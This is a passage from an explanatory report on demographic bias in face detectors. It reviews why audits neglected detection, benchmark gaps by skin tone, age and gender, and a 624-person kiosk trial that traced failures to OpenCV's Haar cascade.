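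The benchmark's rules created another obstacle. Its makers keep the boxes for half of the images secret, and developers send in their results for scoring. This prevents developers from fitting a detector to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from adding demographic labels to those boxes. Yang and colleagues therefore had to work with the other half, most of which is the training set that many detectors learn from. That left only the validation set, about 3,200 images, for testing detectors on photographs they had not learned from. The team had 12,000 of the faces in that set labelled.

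The lack of labels was a real obstacle, but researchers could overcome it with moderate effort or expense. Yang and colleagues paid a commercial service for labels. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* used 1,200 images gathered from the web and labelled for the study, because the parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades were under legal review when requested. WIDER FACE had been available for several years by then, and anyone could have added labels to part of it. Buolamwini and Gebru also had no suitable collection for their audit of gender classifiers, so they made one. The labels were therefore missing partly because researchers had shown little interest in auditing face detection.

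### A technology that buyers take for granted

Auditors may have passed over face detection partly because people regarded it as a solved problem. Cook and colleagues write that "in some ways, face detection is viewed as a commodity technology", meaning a standard part that developers can get from many suppliers without much comparison. As evidence, they note that beginners' tutorials use the detectors in OpenCV and dlib, and that people download OpenCV's Python package more than half a million times a day. They add that customers who buy biometric systems generally do not ask how well the detector works, and that researchers concentrate on the matcher, the component that compares two faces, because many consider it the harder problem.

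Cook and colleagues do not cite a survey of buyers, so the statement about customers is based only on their word. They are in a good position to know, however, because most of them work at a laboratory that tests biometric systems and one works for the US Department of Homeland Security, which paid for the research.

Benchmark scores gave people some reason for confidence. Yang, Luo and colleagues wrote in 2015 that modern detectors easily found faces seen nearly from the front. By 2018 detectors had also improved greatly on difficult pictures. *PyramidBox* (2018) introduced a neural-network detector with an average precision of 95.6% on the easy part of WIDER FACE's test set and 88.7% on the hard part. The four detectors in the original WIDER FACE paper had scored below 30% on the hard part. Some of this progress came from WIDER FACE itself, because PyramidBox's developers trained their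 detector on it, while the four older detectors had learned from other collections.

We can learn little from these scores about the detectors in many products. A developer who installs OpenCV can choose between the old Haar cascade and a neural network, and Cook and colleagues found the cascade in a kiosk that was being prepared for wide use. People who hear that detection is a solved problem may not realise that the claim refers to much newer software than theirs.

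Specialists in detection kept publishing new detectors and competing to detect small and half-hidden faces, so they did not behave as though the problem was solved. The commodity view therefore fits them less well than it fits buyers, product developers and fairness researchers, who mostly took an existing detector and moved on to the stage that interested them.

### Tests with almost no errors

Anyone who did check a detector on portraits would have found few missed faces. Before their kiosk trial, Cook and colleagues took photographs of the volunteers suitable for an identity document. The volunteers faced the camera in front of a grey background, with a neutral expression and no glasses or hats. The researchers later ran three detectors on these 624 pictures. OpenCV's Haar cascade missed two faces, while dlib's detector and a neural network missed none.

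Such a test cannot reveal a difference between groups. Two errors are too few to compare, and a result of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If a detector misses none of $n$ faces, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is approximately

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For a group of 100 people, that is 3%. A detector that misses one person in 50 from that group, and hardly anyone from the others, could still have a fair chance of a perfect score.

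Cook and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why nobody noticed the kiosk's problem during development. The test conditions may have been easy, or the tests may have included too few people with dark skin for the kiosk's failures on them to affect the overall result. Both are conjectures, because they do not describe the manufacturer's tests.

Gender Shades and NIST's test also relied mostly on posed portraits, so even a deliberate search would have found few missed faces. But *FairFace* reported missed faces in everyday photographs in 2019, and almost nobody followed up that finding for two years. The lack of visible errors therefore cannot fully explain why auditors passed over detection.

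### Two meanings of "detection"

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to believe that someone has already audited face detection. In research on objects, "recognition" often means identifying what kind of thing something is, such as a cat, while in research on faces it usually means identifying whose face it is. Huang and colleagues explain this difference in a footnote. "Detection" causes similar confusion when researchers use it to mean classification.

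The usual example is *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a way to reduce racial and gender bias in "facial detection systems". The researchers trained a neural network to detect whether an image contained a face, using 400,000 small images, half of them cropped faces of celebrities and half pictures without people. During training, the network also identified which kinds of face were rare in the data, and the program then showed it those faces more often.

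The researchers tested the network on the 1,270 parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades. They cut each portrait into overlapping windows of several sizes and counted the portrait as correct if the network classified any window as a face. They did not check whether that window contained the politician's face. Every portrait showed a face, so a program that classified every window as a face would have scored 100%. The researchers call this measure both accuracy and precision, but because the test included no pictures without faces, it is only the share of portraits with a positive result. That share rose from 95.1% to 97.4% with the strongest version of the method, and the differences between groups shrank.

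The Viola-Jones detector also works by moving a window across a picture, so Amini and colleagues had most of the parts of a detector. They did not compare the chosen window with the real face or count false detections, and an audit of detection needs both steps.

The same paper confuses detection with recognition when it describes earlier research. It cites a 2012 study by Brendan Klare and others as an analysis showing that "the face detection system" used by US law enforcement was less accurate for dark-skinned women aged 18 to 30. According to Yang and colleagues, the study dealt with recognition and reported results for sex, race and age separately.

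There is no evidence that Amini and colleagues led anyone to drop an audit, although a reader of their paper could easily conclude that researchers had found bias in face detection in 2012 and had a remedy by 2019. The two teams known to have noticed the confusion went ahead with their own studies, and *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* uses the confusion to argue that more research was necessary.

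### Rules that concentrate on identification

Regulators and companies have mostly treated detection as the less risky part of facial analysis. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems by their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes identifying people at a distance, inferring their emotions and sorting them by sensitive characteristics such as race, but not face detection by itself. A detector can still come under the strict rules as part of a high-risk product, such as software that watches for cheating in exams or some systems for detecting people at borders.

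European data-protection regulators distinguish detection from identification in a similar way. In 2022 their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), published draft guidance on police use of face recognition, *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology*. The EDPB explains that a camera is not a facial recognition system, because software must first process a photograph in a specific way to extract biometric data from it. Detecting faces does not necessarily count as facial recognition either, although data-protection law can still apply. The EDPB sees the greatest risk when software compares every face that enters an area with a large database, without the people's active involvement.

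Microsoft's policy follows the same order of risk. In June 2022, the company's announcement *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* introduced three levels of access to its face services. New customers had to apply to use facial recognition. Microsoft withdrew general access to the features that estimate emotion, gender and age. Detection, including bounding boxes, landmarks and head pose, stayed open to everyone without an application.

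In the announcement, Microsoft also offered customers tools for measuring the fairness of verification, but not detection, on their own data. It had realised that poor pictures caused some errors it had first put down to unfairness, and it acknowledged that such pictures could be more common in some demographic groups. It therefore added a function that warns of bad lighting or blur. Customers reach this function through the face detector, so it is unlikely to help when a picture is so dark that the detector finds no face.

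These rules make sense if the danger is that someone will learn too much about a person. A detector that misses a face reveals nothing about the person, so a privacy regulator has little reason to worry. A ranking based on surveillance does not capture the harm of a missed face, which is being left out of a service that works for others.

Companies that use face detection have an interest in distinguishing it from recognition. Respondus, which sells exam-monitoring software, published an account of its detector's fairness, *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring* (Klum and Smetters, 2022). In it, Klum and Smetters compare confusing detection and recognition to confusing baking powder and baking soda. They point out that nearly all digital cameras detect faces to focus, and write that there is "little controversy with this technology amongst regulators and the public at large".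 That may be true of cameras, where a missed face results in a blurred picture, but it is a weak argument about exams, where software that fails to find a student's face will flag the student as missing.

The draft guidance and Microsoft's policy date from 2022, and the AI Act from 2024, so none of them can have caused researchers to neglect detection in 2018. But they are good evidence that powerful institutions considered detection harmless, and many people probably thought so earlier.

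### Harm that leaves no record

A wrongful arrest based on face recognition produces a named suspect, a police file and perhaps a court case. A person whom a detector misses may notice only that a gate does not open or a camera does not follow them, and if the miss happens in a search of stored photographs, they will never find out. Klum and Smetters observe that most news stories about fairness concern software that analyses faces, and that in the worst cases its mistakes implicate people in crimes they did not commit. They have no figures on press coverage, and it is an inference that this coverage influenced what researchers chose to study.

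Missed faces also take more work to study than wrong matches. An investigator can find wrong matches by checking the matches a system reports, but finding missed faces requires searching all the original pictures, including those for which the system reported nothing. Similarly, the makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild could delete false detections by looking through the detector's output, but they would have had to search the whole archive of news photographs to restore the people it had missed.

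Wrongful arrests can't explain why researchers first chose to study recognition, however, because the first widely reported case in the United States, the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020, came after both Gender Shades and NIST's demographic tests. Some failures of detection were also highly visible. The video of the HP webcam and Buolamwini's white mask are among the best-known examples of bias in facial analysis, and anyone can understand them at once. Yet for years they led mainly to research on later stages.

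### What changed in 2021?

A good explanation of the neglect should also help to explain why five research groups published studies within two years, beginning in 2021.

The lack of data fits the timing best. In 2021 Facebook (now Meta) released Casual Conversations, the video collection that Menezes and colleagues used for their audit later that year. It has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people, and trained annotators labelled skin type and marked which videos were dark. The participants had agreed to be recorded, so they did not have to pass a face detector to be included. Klum and Smetters used it too, because privacy rules prevented them from sharing videos of real exams. But new data cannot explain the timing for all five groups. Yang and colleagues, who added labels to a benchmark from 2015, and Ferreira and colleagues, who used pictures from a transport system, could have begun sooner.

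Visible harm may have contributed to the later interest in face detection. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* begins with a then-recent controversy over Twitter's automatic picture cropping, which favoured young and light-skinned people. Cropping differs from face detection, but the case drew attention to software that determines which faces people see before any analysis begins.

Officials remained relaxed about face detection while research on it grew, so a change in the rules did not prompt the first studies. Regulation may matter more for recent work. Cook and colleagues place their kiosk trial in the context of the AI Act and two US government reports from 2024, all of which encourage testing under realistic conditions. Testing under such rules can expose a faulty detector even if the rules never mention detection, because testers have to run the whole system.

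Researchers may have turned to face detection simply because few had studied it, even if none of these barriers had fallen. By 2021 many researchers had already studied bias in recognition and gender classification, so someone who wanted to contribute something new had a reason to look at detection, which comes before both. The repeated claims to be first are consistent with this. Fairness research as a whole was also growing, so an increase as small as five groups would have been likely anyway.

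Interest grew as detectors improved, whereas the commodity view implies that it should have declined. That view may still explain why so little of the new research tests detectors in commercial products. As late as 2025, Cook and colleagues wrote that buyers generally do not ask about detection, and a manufacturer has little reason to publish figures that no customer requests.

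## Which faces do detectors miss in benchmark tests?

In most benchmark tests, detectors do worse on older people than on younger adults, and worse on people with darker skin than on people with lighter skin. They do worse on men in some tests and on women in others, though worse results for men are more common. There is almost no evidence about people with disabilities or facial differences.

Most of the gaps between groups are a few percentage points, and they vary widely between detectors. In a large 2025 test, one popular detector did clearly worse on the darkest skin, while another did about equally well on every skin type.

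Several studies average recall over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If a detector's box has an IoU of 0.78 with the true box, it passes six of the ten thresholds, so the face counts as 0.6 of a detection. An average recall of 0.65 therefore doesn't mean that the detector missed 35% of the faces, and a gap between two groups may partly reflect less accurate boxes for one group.

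### Darker skin in everyday photographs

Yang and colleagues measured the gaps on WIDER FACE, using labels they had bought for part of the dataset. To vary the training faces, they had a program guess each person's race and gender, and stopped adding white men once they had enough. Moussi and colleagues object that such a program can pass its own bias on to the data. That matters to anyone who trains a detector with those labels, but it hardly affects the measured gaps, because Yang's team chose the validation faces at random.

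The team tested two versions of RetinaFace, a small one suited to phones and a larger, more accurate one. The small version had lower recall for darker-skinned groups than for lighter-skinned ones. The standard deviation across skin tones was 1.3 percentage points for the small version and 1.0 for the large one. If the groups were the six Fitzpatrick types, a standard deviation of 1.3 points means the best and worst groups differed by about 2.5 to 4.5 points.

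A team at Sony AI has since tested detectors on FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, which it introduced in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). The team paid people to send in pictures of themselves, obtained their consent, and asked for their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Annotators then drew the face boxes. By comparison, every video in Casual Conversations, the collection that Menezes and colleagues used, comes from North America.

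The team compared demographic groups on eight tasks, including face detection. The paper's supplement gives the average recall of MTCNN and RetinaFace on FHIBE, WIDER FACE and COCO, a general collection of everyday scenes.

| Collection and detector | Women | Men | Darkest skin | Lightest skin | Youngest adults | Oldest adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE, MTCNN | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
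| FHIBE, RetinaFace | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| WIDER FACE, MTCNN | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| WIDER FACE, RetinaFace | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| COCO, MTCNN | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | – | – |
| COCO, RetinaFace | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | – | – |

For FHIBE, "women" and "men" are people who use the pronouns "she" and "he". For COCO, the skin columns compare two groups, dark and light.

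MTCNN has a clear skin-tone gap on FHIBE. Its recall was highest for the second-lightest type, at 0.72, and fell steadily to 0.63 for the darkest. The lightest type, at 0.68, does not fit the trend, but it is the smallest group, with 533 images. RetinaFace's recall was 0.79 or 0.80 for all six types. The results by ancestry look similar. MTCNN's recall was 0.64 for people of African ancestry and 0.71 for people of Asian ancestry, while RetinaFace's was 0.80 for both. On WIDER FACE, RetinaFace's recall varied by only three points across the skin types, with no steady trend. On COCO, both detectors did slightly better on darker skin, but the darker group has only 149 images, so a difference of one or two points means little.

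The size of a skin-tone gap therefore depends on the detector and the pictures, and a newer or better-trained detector may have hardly any gap. Even MTCNN's gap on FHIBE is hard to attribute to skin tone alone. Participants used 785 camera models, and nearly half of the pictures come from Africa, so skin tone varies along with camera, place and light.

The skin-tone labels are also uncertain. When the Sony team's own experts judged apparent skin tone in a sample of pictures, they agreed with the supplied labels only about half the time. Such disagreement may have shrunk the measured gap.

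*FHIBE*, the team's summary for a wider audience, reports that models tended to perform better for people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task. This is not a finding about face detection in particular. RetinaFace showed no such tendency on FHIBE, and four programs that detect whole people did three to five points better on the darkest skin than on the lightest.

Two Brazilian studies from 2021 support the more familiar finding with different pictures. Menezes and colleagues found that four of their five detectors were most likely to miss people in the darker-skinned groups. Ferreira and colleagues found higher error rates for Black men and women in pictures from public transport in Salvador. This statistical association cannot show whether skin, lighting or camera position caused the difference. Moussi and colleagues also found lower recall for Black faces than for the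 other three ethnic groups in their data.

### Clear portraits and damaged pictures

*FairDeFace* reports some of the smallest gaps. It ran five detectors on four collections of undisguised faces to choose one for its later tests of face disguises. It recorded the share of faces each detector found and did not score how well the boxes fitted. It counted a result as biased if one group's detection rate was lower than another's by more than a tolerance, which it varied from 2% to 20%.

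MTCNN found nearly every face in all four collections, and its detection rates for any two groups differed by no more than 2%. OpenCV's detector did worse on Black people and on men, and worst on Black men. In DemogPairs, a collection with six groups defined by race and gender, OpenCV's detection rates differed by more than 2% for 87% of the pairs of groups, and by more than 20% for 33% of them. Dlib's detector mainly did worse on men, by smaller margins. The gap between groups can therefore be small or large on the same pictures, depending on the detector.

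RetinaFace and SSD, another neural-network detector, found almost every face in three of the collections and showed no bias there. In the fourth, Balanced Faces in the Wild, RetinaFace found only 28% of the faces and SSD almost none. MTCNN found nearly everyone in the same pictures, so poor image quality, which the developers blame, cannot be the whole explanation. Some detectors may, for example, have trouble because the pictures contain little besides a face.

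MTCNN most likely achieved its excellent result here, despite its nine-point gap on FHIBE, because the pictures were easier. All four collections come from research on recognition or facial attributes, where a detector has usually selected the faces in advance. *FairDeFace* also did not penalise loosely fitting boxes, whereas Xiang and colleagues did.

The gap appeared when image quality fell. One of the disguises, DP-Snow, replaces a share of the pixels in a face with grey. MTCNN still found about 90% of these faces, but it now showed what the developers call severe bias against Black men in two collections and against Black people in a third, which has no gender labels.

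Dooley and colleagues studied damaged pictures on a much larger scale. They tested commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three academic detectors: MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. The original photographs came from four collections. Adience and UTKFace mostly show one main face per picture, MIAP shows whole scenes, and Casual Conversations supplied single frames of video. To keep large groups from dominating, they took no more than 1,500 pictures from any combination of attributes, such as young women with dark skin.

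Each detector's output on the original picture served as the ground truth, so the scores measure stability rather than missed faces. A detector can even lose points for an improvement, such as when it mistakes a clock for a face in the original but not in the damaged copy.

All six detectors were less stable on darker skin. Only the Casual Conversations dataset had skin-tone labels, which the researchers grouped into the lighter and darker halves of the Fitzpatrick scale. The differences were statistically significant but small, with odds ratios of up to about 1.1, which corresponds to a drop of less than two percentage points at an average precision of 0.75. The difference was largest among the youngest people and shrank with age.

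Dim light made the output of every detector except YOLO5Face less stable. Surprisingly, the difference in stability between darker- and lighter-skinned people fell to zero in the dimly lit videos. The benchmark's method may partly explain this. If a detector misses many darker-skinned people in the original dim picture, the benchmark has no boxes to compare for them, and the people who remain are those whose faces were easier to detect. Dooley and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they say their benchmark does not examine causes.

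The commercial services withstood noise better than the academic detectors as a group, although MogFace beat all three services on UTKFace. The researchers found no systematic difference in fairness between the two kinds, even though the companies had been under public pressure about bias since 2018 and the academic detectors had no fairness measures. A commercial detector had the largest disparity for skin type and lighting, and an academic one had the largest for age on every collection except Casual Conversations.

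### Older people

The results for age are the most consistent. Dooley and colleagues found that all six detectors were less stable on the oldest group than on middle-aged people in all four collections. These gaps were also the largest in the study. The scale on the chart of age disparities runs to an odds ratio of 3, while the one for skin type ends near 1.1. The age gap was widest on MIAP, and the researchers suggest this may be because its pictures show whole scenes, sometimes with several faces.

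Menezes and colleagues found that all five detectors they tested had a high risk of missing people aged 46 to 85. Xiang and colleagues tested two detectors on FHIBE and WIDER FACE, and both had their lowest recall in the oldest group on each dataset. RetinaFace had no skin-tone gap on FHIBE, but its recall was three points lower for people over 60 than for people under 40. On WIDER FACE, its recall was six points lower for the oldest group than for young adults.

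Two groups reported, in 2021 and 2022, that face detectors perform worse for older people. Xiang and colleagues later listed this bias among those that were "previously undocumented", which may be true of some of their eight tasks but not of face detection.

A more accurate detector does not necessarily perform more equally across age groups. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the larger version of RetinaFace had smaller gaps than the small one for gender and skin tone, but its standard deviation across age groups was almost the same, at 1.51 percentage points compared with 1.54.

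| Version of RetinaFace | Average recall | Standard deviation, gender | Standard deviation, age | Standard deviation, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.2% | 1.55 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| Large | 70.9% | 1.08 | 1.51 | 0.96 |

Nobody has shown that old faces are themselves harder to detect. Older people wear glasses more often and may be photographed in different settings, either of which could contribute to the misses. The studies also define "older" differently, starting at 46 in one result, 60 in another and 65 in a third. They agree that detectors do worse on older faces, but provide little evidence of the age at which the problem starts.

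Yang and colleagues found that their detector did best on people aged 18 and under, although WIDER FACE contains relatively few of them. They believe this is because young people tend to appear in the centre of the picture, often in clean portraits. If so, the result reflects how easy portraits are to detect, and we cannot infer from it how well detectors find children in a crowd. FHIBE cannot be used to test this because all its participants are adults.

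### Men or women?

Menezes and colleagues reported that detectors miss women more often, while *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* reported that they miss men more often. In 2026, Moussi and colleagues still described the evidence as contradictory, but detectors also did worse on men in most of the other tests.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Menezes and colleagues | Faces missed in video frames | All five detectors had a high risk of missing women |
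| *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* | Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 | MTCNN found 85.5% of women and 72.8% of men |
| Dooley and colleagues | Changes in output after damage to the picture | Worse for men in 19 of 24 cases, for women in 4 |
| *FairDeFace* | Faces found, with no test of fit | OpenCV and dlib worse for men, MTCNN equal |
| Xiang and colleagues | Average recall at ten IoU requirements | Men 1 to 8 points lower in all six comparisons |

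Dooley and colleagues tested six detectors on four collections, for 24 cases in all, and found no difference in one of them. Moussi and colleagues also found men's faces slightly harder to detect, after making sure the test pictures were about equally difficult for each group.

*Are Face Detection Models Biased?* reports by far the largest gap, 12.7 percentage points, but its test set had only 288 faces. If half were men and half women, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 22 points.

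The researchers also found that part of the gap came from their own labels, because some of the hand-drawn "true" boxes were too loose. Suppose a face fits exactly into a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector draws that square. If an annotator has drawn a square of 145 by 145 pixels around it, taking in the hair and some background, the IoU is

$$\frac{100\times100}{145\times145}\approx0.48$$

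and the face counts as missed. If annotators draw loose boxes more often around men than around women, the detector appears to miss more men even when it marks both equally well.

Such artefacts are hard to notice in a table of results. The FHIBE boxes are more reliable in this respect, since the team's experts redrew boxes for a sample of pictures and these had an average IoU of 0.98 with the supplied ones. MTCNN and RetinaFace still did two or three points better on women in FHIBE. On COCO, the two detectors have almost the same low recall, although RetinaFace is far ahead on the other two collections. The true boxes in COCO may follow a different convention from the one the detectors learned, which would lower recall for both.

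Loose boxes cannot explain every result in which men fare worse. Dooley and colleagues used no hand-drawn boxes, and *FairDeFace* did not score how well boxes fit, yet in both studies several detectors still did worse on men. Dooley and colleagues suggest that hair may matter, because it can make a woman's head take up more of the picture, but they had no measurements of whole heads to test this.

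A shortage of men in the training data is not a promising explanation either. RetinaFace was trained on WIDER FACE, which contains more men than women. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* reports that fine-tuning detectors (training them further on new examples) with a balanced set of faces made them more accurate but did not make the results for men and women more equal.

Menezes and colleagues found the opposite when they tested five detectors on 550,000 video frames. Their evidence is weaker than the number of frames suggests, because the frames show only about 365 people, each appearing in roughly 1,500. Suppose there were 180 women and 180 men, and a detector failed throughout the videos of ten women and five men. The measured gap would be 2.8 percentage points across hundreds of thousands of frames, but it would come from a difference of five people, who might simply have sat in bad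 light. The agreement among the five detectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them processed the same people.

Participants in *Casual Conversations* (Hazirbas, 2021) stated their own gender, so doubtful gender labels are unlikely to explain the disagreement, at least for this study. Dooley and colleagues used frames from the same collection but measured how stable a detector's output was when the pictures were damaged, instead of how many faces it missed. Both results can be correct, because a detector could miss more women in the original pictures and still change its output more often for men in the damaged ones.

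Results are more consistent across studies for skin tone than for gender, probably because skin tone affects pictures in a more uniform way. Darker skin reflects less light, so the face tends to lose contrast in a badly exposed picture, whichever collection the picture comes from. Gender has no single effect of this kind. It is associated with hair length, beards, make-up, headwear and the occasions on which people take pictures, and these differ between collections. Detectors may do better on women in a set with many portraits of actresses, and better on men in one where many women wear headscarves. This explanation fits the results, but no study has tested it by comparing men and women with the same hair, pose and lighting.

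The agreement on skin tone is also weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because several used the same datasets. Yang and colleagues, Moussi and colleagues and part of the Sony test all used WIDER FACE, while Menezes and colleagues and Dooley and colleagues drew on Casual Conversations. The pictures from Salvador and FHIBE are separate evidence, and the results on them follow the same pattern for most of the detectors tested. The clear exception is RetinaFace on FHIBE.

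### Disability and facial difference

The detection studies compare people by gender, age, skin tone, race or ancestry. They give no recall figures for people with a disability, or for people whose faces look different because of a medical condition, an injury or surgery. Research on later stages of facial analysis has begun to include some of these people.

Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, tested commercial services from Amazon and Clarifai on 200 pictures of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. Both services correctly identified the gender of 85% of the males with Down syndrome. For males without it, Amazon's was correct for 94% and Clarifai's for 97%. The services also labelled adults with Down syndrome as children more often than they did other adults.

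These results concern gender, age and descriptive labels, and they do not show whether detectors miss people with Down syndrome. The researchers chose the pictures by hand, and most met the usual rules for pose, lighting and expression. For the gender and age tests, they used versions cropped to the face. Such pictures suit a study of classification, but they are a poor test of detection because the faces are easy to find.

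FHIBE could help fill part of this gap. It has hand-drawn face boxes and labels for birthmarks, scars, burns and growths on the face, so a researcher could compare a detector's recall for people with and without these features. The supplement's face-detection tables cover only pronouns, skin tone, age and ancestry. The Sony team also asked participants about difficulties with hearing, vision, thinking, walking and self-care, but to protect their privacy it releases the answers only as totals, so outsiders cannot link them to particular pictures.

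Even with suitable labels, a small sample would limit what such a test could show. If a detector found all 30 people with facial burns in a collection, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 10%.

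## What happened when two face-capture kiosks were tested on 624 people?

A face-capture kiosk has to take its own picture of a person who may be wearing a hat or looking the wrong way, whereas benchmarks test detectors on existing pictures. The best evidence on how well kiosks do this for different people comes from the trial by Cook and colleagues, in which 624 volunteers used two kiosks intended for processing travellers. Both kiosks were already in limited service, and the trial was meant to establish whether they were ready for wide use.

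Staff at the Maryland Test Facility planned and ran the trial. According to *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), the facility is affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has operated since 2014, and recruits volunteers from the general public.

Cook and colleagues call the kiosks System A and System B and do not name the products. Each volunteer stood on a floor marker while the kiosk tried to take one picture of their face. System A gave all its instructions automatically. At System B, an operator started the capture and told the volunteer when it was over, but answered no questions. Each kiosk then ran its own quality check on the picture. System A used a proprietary face detector that the paper does not describe. System B used two of OpenCV's Haar cascades, one for frontal faces and one for eyes.

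System A failed to acquire 2 of the 624 people (0.32%), and System B failed to acquire 44 (7.05%). Only one person failed on both. Because the same people used both kiosks, System B cannot have done worse by drawing a more difficult group. Of the 44 people who succeeded on one kiosk and failed on the other, 43 failed on System B. If the kiosks were equally good, these 44 would split about evenly, and McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

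$$\chi^2=\frac{(|43-1|-1)^2}{43+1}\approx 38.2$$

A value this large would arise by chance less than once in a billion trials. Every volunteer used System A first, so the order could in principle have affected the result. But practice on System A should have made the task easier on System B.

### Whom did System B fail?

The failure rates differed most between people with and without head coverings, and between people with darker and lighter skin.

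| Characteristic | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Head covering | 4.6% without | 24.1% with |
| Skin lightness | 0% in one band of lighter skin | 17.7% in the darkest band |
| Glasses | 3.3% without | 15.4% with |
| Age | 4.4% at 31 to 45 | 11.3% at 61 and over |
| Race | 4.0% for White volunteers | 9.4% for Black volunteers |
| Sex | 4.8% for women | 9.6% for men |
| Height | 5.7% in the shortest group | 9.2% in the tallest group |

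The paper's table of how many people wore glasses and head coverings appears to have its "yes" and "no" columns swapped. It lists 429 people with glasses at System B, but a failure rate of 15.38% among them would mean 66 failures, and the kiosk had only 44 in all. With the columns exchanged, 195 people wore glasses and 79 had a head covering. The failures then total 44 whether they are split by glasses (30 with, 14 without) or by head covering (19 with, 25 without). As printed, the table implies that about seven in eight volunteers had covered their heads, but the apparent error doesn't change the study's conclusions.

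The raw rates overlap, since a man of 70 with glasses counts in several rows. To separate the characteristics, Cook and colleagues fitted the logistic model described earlier, in which each characteristic adds to the logarithm of the odds of failure. They chose among versions of the model by the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln\hat L$$

where $k$ is the number of coefficients, $n$ the number of people and $\hat L$ a measure of how well the model fits. Lower is better. With 624 people, each extra coefficient adds 6.4 to the score, so a characteristic stays in only if it improves the fit by more than that. Four did:

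$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=-4.23-0.63\,L+1.90\,H+1.92\,G+0.52\,A$$

$L$ is skin lightness and $A$ is age, both in standard deviations from the average. $H$ and $G$ are 1 for a person with a head covering or glasses and 0 otherwise. For someone of average age and skin lightness who wears neither, only the first number remains, and the predicted failure rate is 1.4%. Wearing glasses or a head covering multiplies the odds of failure by nearly 7. For people of average age who wear neither, the predicted rate is 8.03% at the skin lightness of the darkest-skinned volunteer and 0.45% at that of the lightest.

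The observed failure rate in the darkest band was 17.7%, higher than the 8.03% predicted for the darkest skin of all, because the band includes people who wore glasses and head coverings. If the darkest-skinned volunteer wore glasses, the model predicts that the failure rate would rise to nearly 40%.

Race, sex and height dropped out of the model. The result for race fits the laboratory's earlier findings on face matching. In a study of eleven commercial systems, summarised by Sirotin (2021), skin lightness also predicted scores better than race did. The kiosk comparison slightly favoured skin lightness, however, because race had three categories and needed two coefficients, so it had to improve the fit twice as much to stay in the model. Cook and colleagues also ran a different selection method, Boruta, which ranked the same four characteristics as the most important.

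The results do not rule out an effect of sex. The raw rates correspond to 28 failures among 292 men and 16 among 332 women. Hats, glasses or age may explain that gap, but with so few failures the model could also have missed a modest effect of sex itself.

### Tracing the fault to a detector

Cook and colleagues suspected System B's face detector. They could not test this fairly on System B's pictures, which left out the people it had failed to capture. System A had captured almost everyone, so they ran three free detectors on its 622 pictures: OpenCV's Haar cascade for frontal faces, dlib's HOG detector, and a neural network that also runs in OpenCV.

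The Haar cascade failed on 8.36% of the pictures (52 people) and dlib's detector on 4.02% (25 people). The neural network found every face. On the posed enrolment portraits of the same volunteers, the cascade had failed on only two and the other detectors on none. Because the faces were the same, the 26-fold rise in the cascade's failure rate must come from how the kiosk photographed people and what they were wearing. People wore no glasses or hats in the portraits, and the study cannot show how much of the rise is due to that.

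The researchers then repeated the modelling for the two detectors with enough failures to analyse. The figures below show how much each characteristic multiplied the odds of failure. A dash means the characteristic dropped out of the model.

| Characteristic | System B itself | OpenCV cascade on System A's pictures | Dlib on System A's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin darker by one standard deviation | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
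| Head covering | 6.7 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Glasses | 6.8 | 7.4 | – |
| Older by one standard deviation | 1.7 | – | – |
| Taller by one standard deviation | – | – | 2.9 |

The oddest effect is that of height on dlib's detector, which the model predicts would fail on 0.02% of people as short as the shortest volunteer and 22.8% of people as tall as the tallest. The second figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 12 percentage points, and rests on 25 failures. Sirotin uses height to illustrate how image quality can vary with a personal characteristic, so that an apparent bias in an algorithm may come from a difference in the pictures. A fixed camera might well photograph tall people from a worse angle.

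### Where the figure of 24% comes from

The study is best known for two failure rates, 24.34% for the darkest skin and 0.28% for the lightest. These are the model's predictions for the OpenCV cascade on System A's pictures, for people without glasses or head coverings. They are easy to mistake for System B's results because the abstract gives them just after a sentence about problems in biometric systems. The equivalent predictions for System B are much closer together, at 8.03% and 0.45%.

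*Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, presents the larger pair of figures as how often "the technology" failed, without mentioning that they are predictions or naming the detector. It also suggests that the older algorithms learned mainly from lighter-skinned faces, which the study did not examine. The article quotes a post by John Howard, one of the researchers: "Please don't use OpenCV in publicly facing applications that deal with faces." That is good advice about the Haar cascade but too broad for OpenCV as a whole, which can also run the neural network that missed nobody.

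The 24.34% estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, because it applies to the edge of the sample, where there are few people. The true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 40%. Even 10% would be far above the rate for light skin, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

### How strong is the case against the detector?

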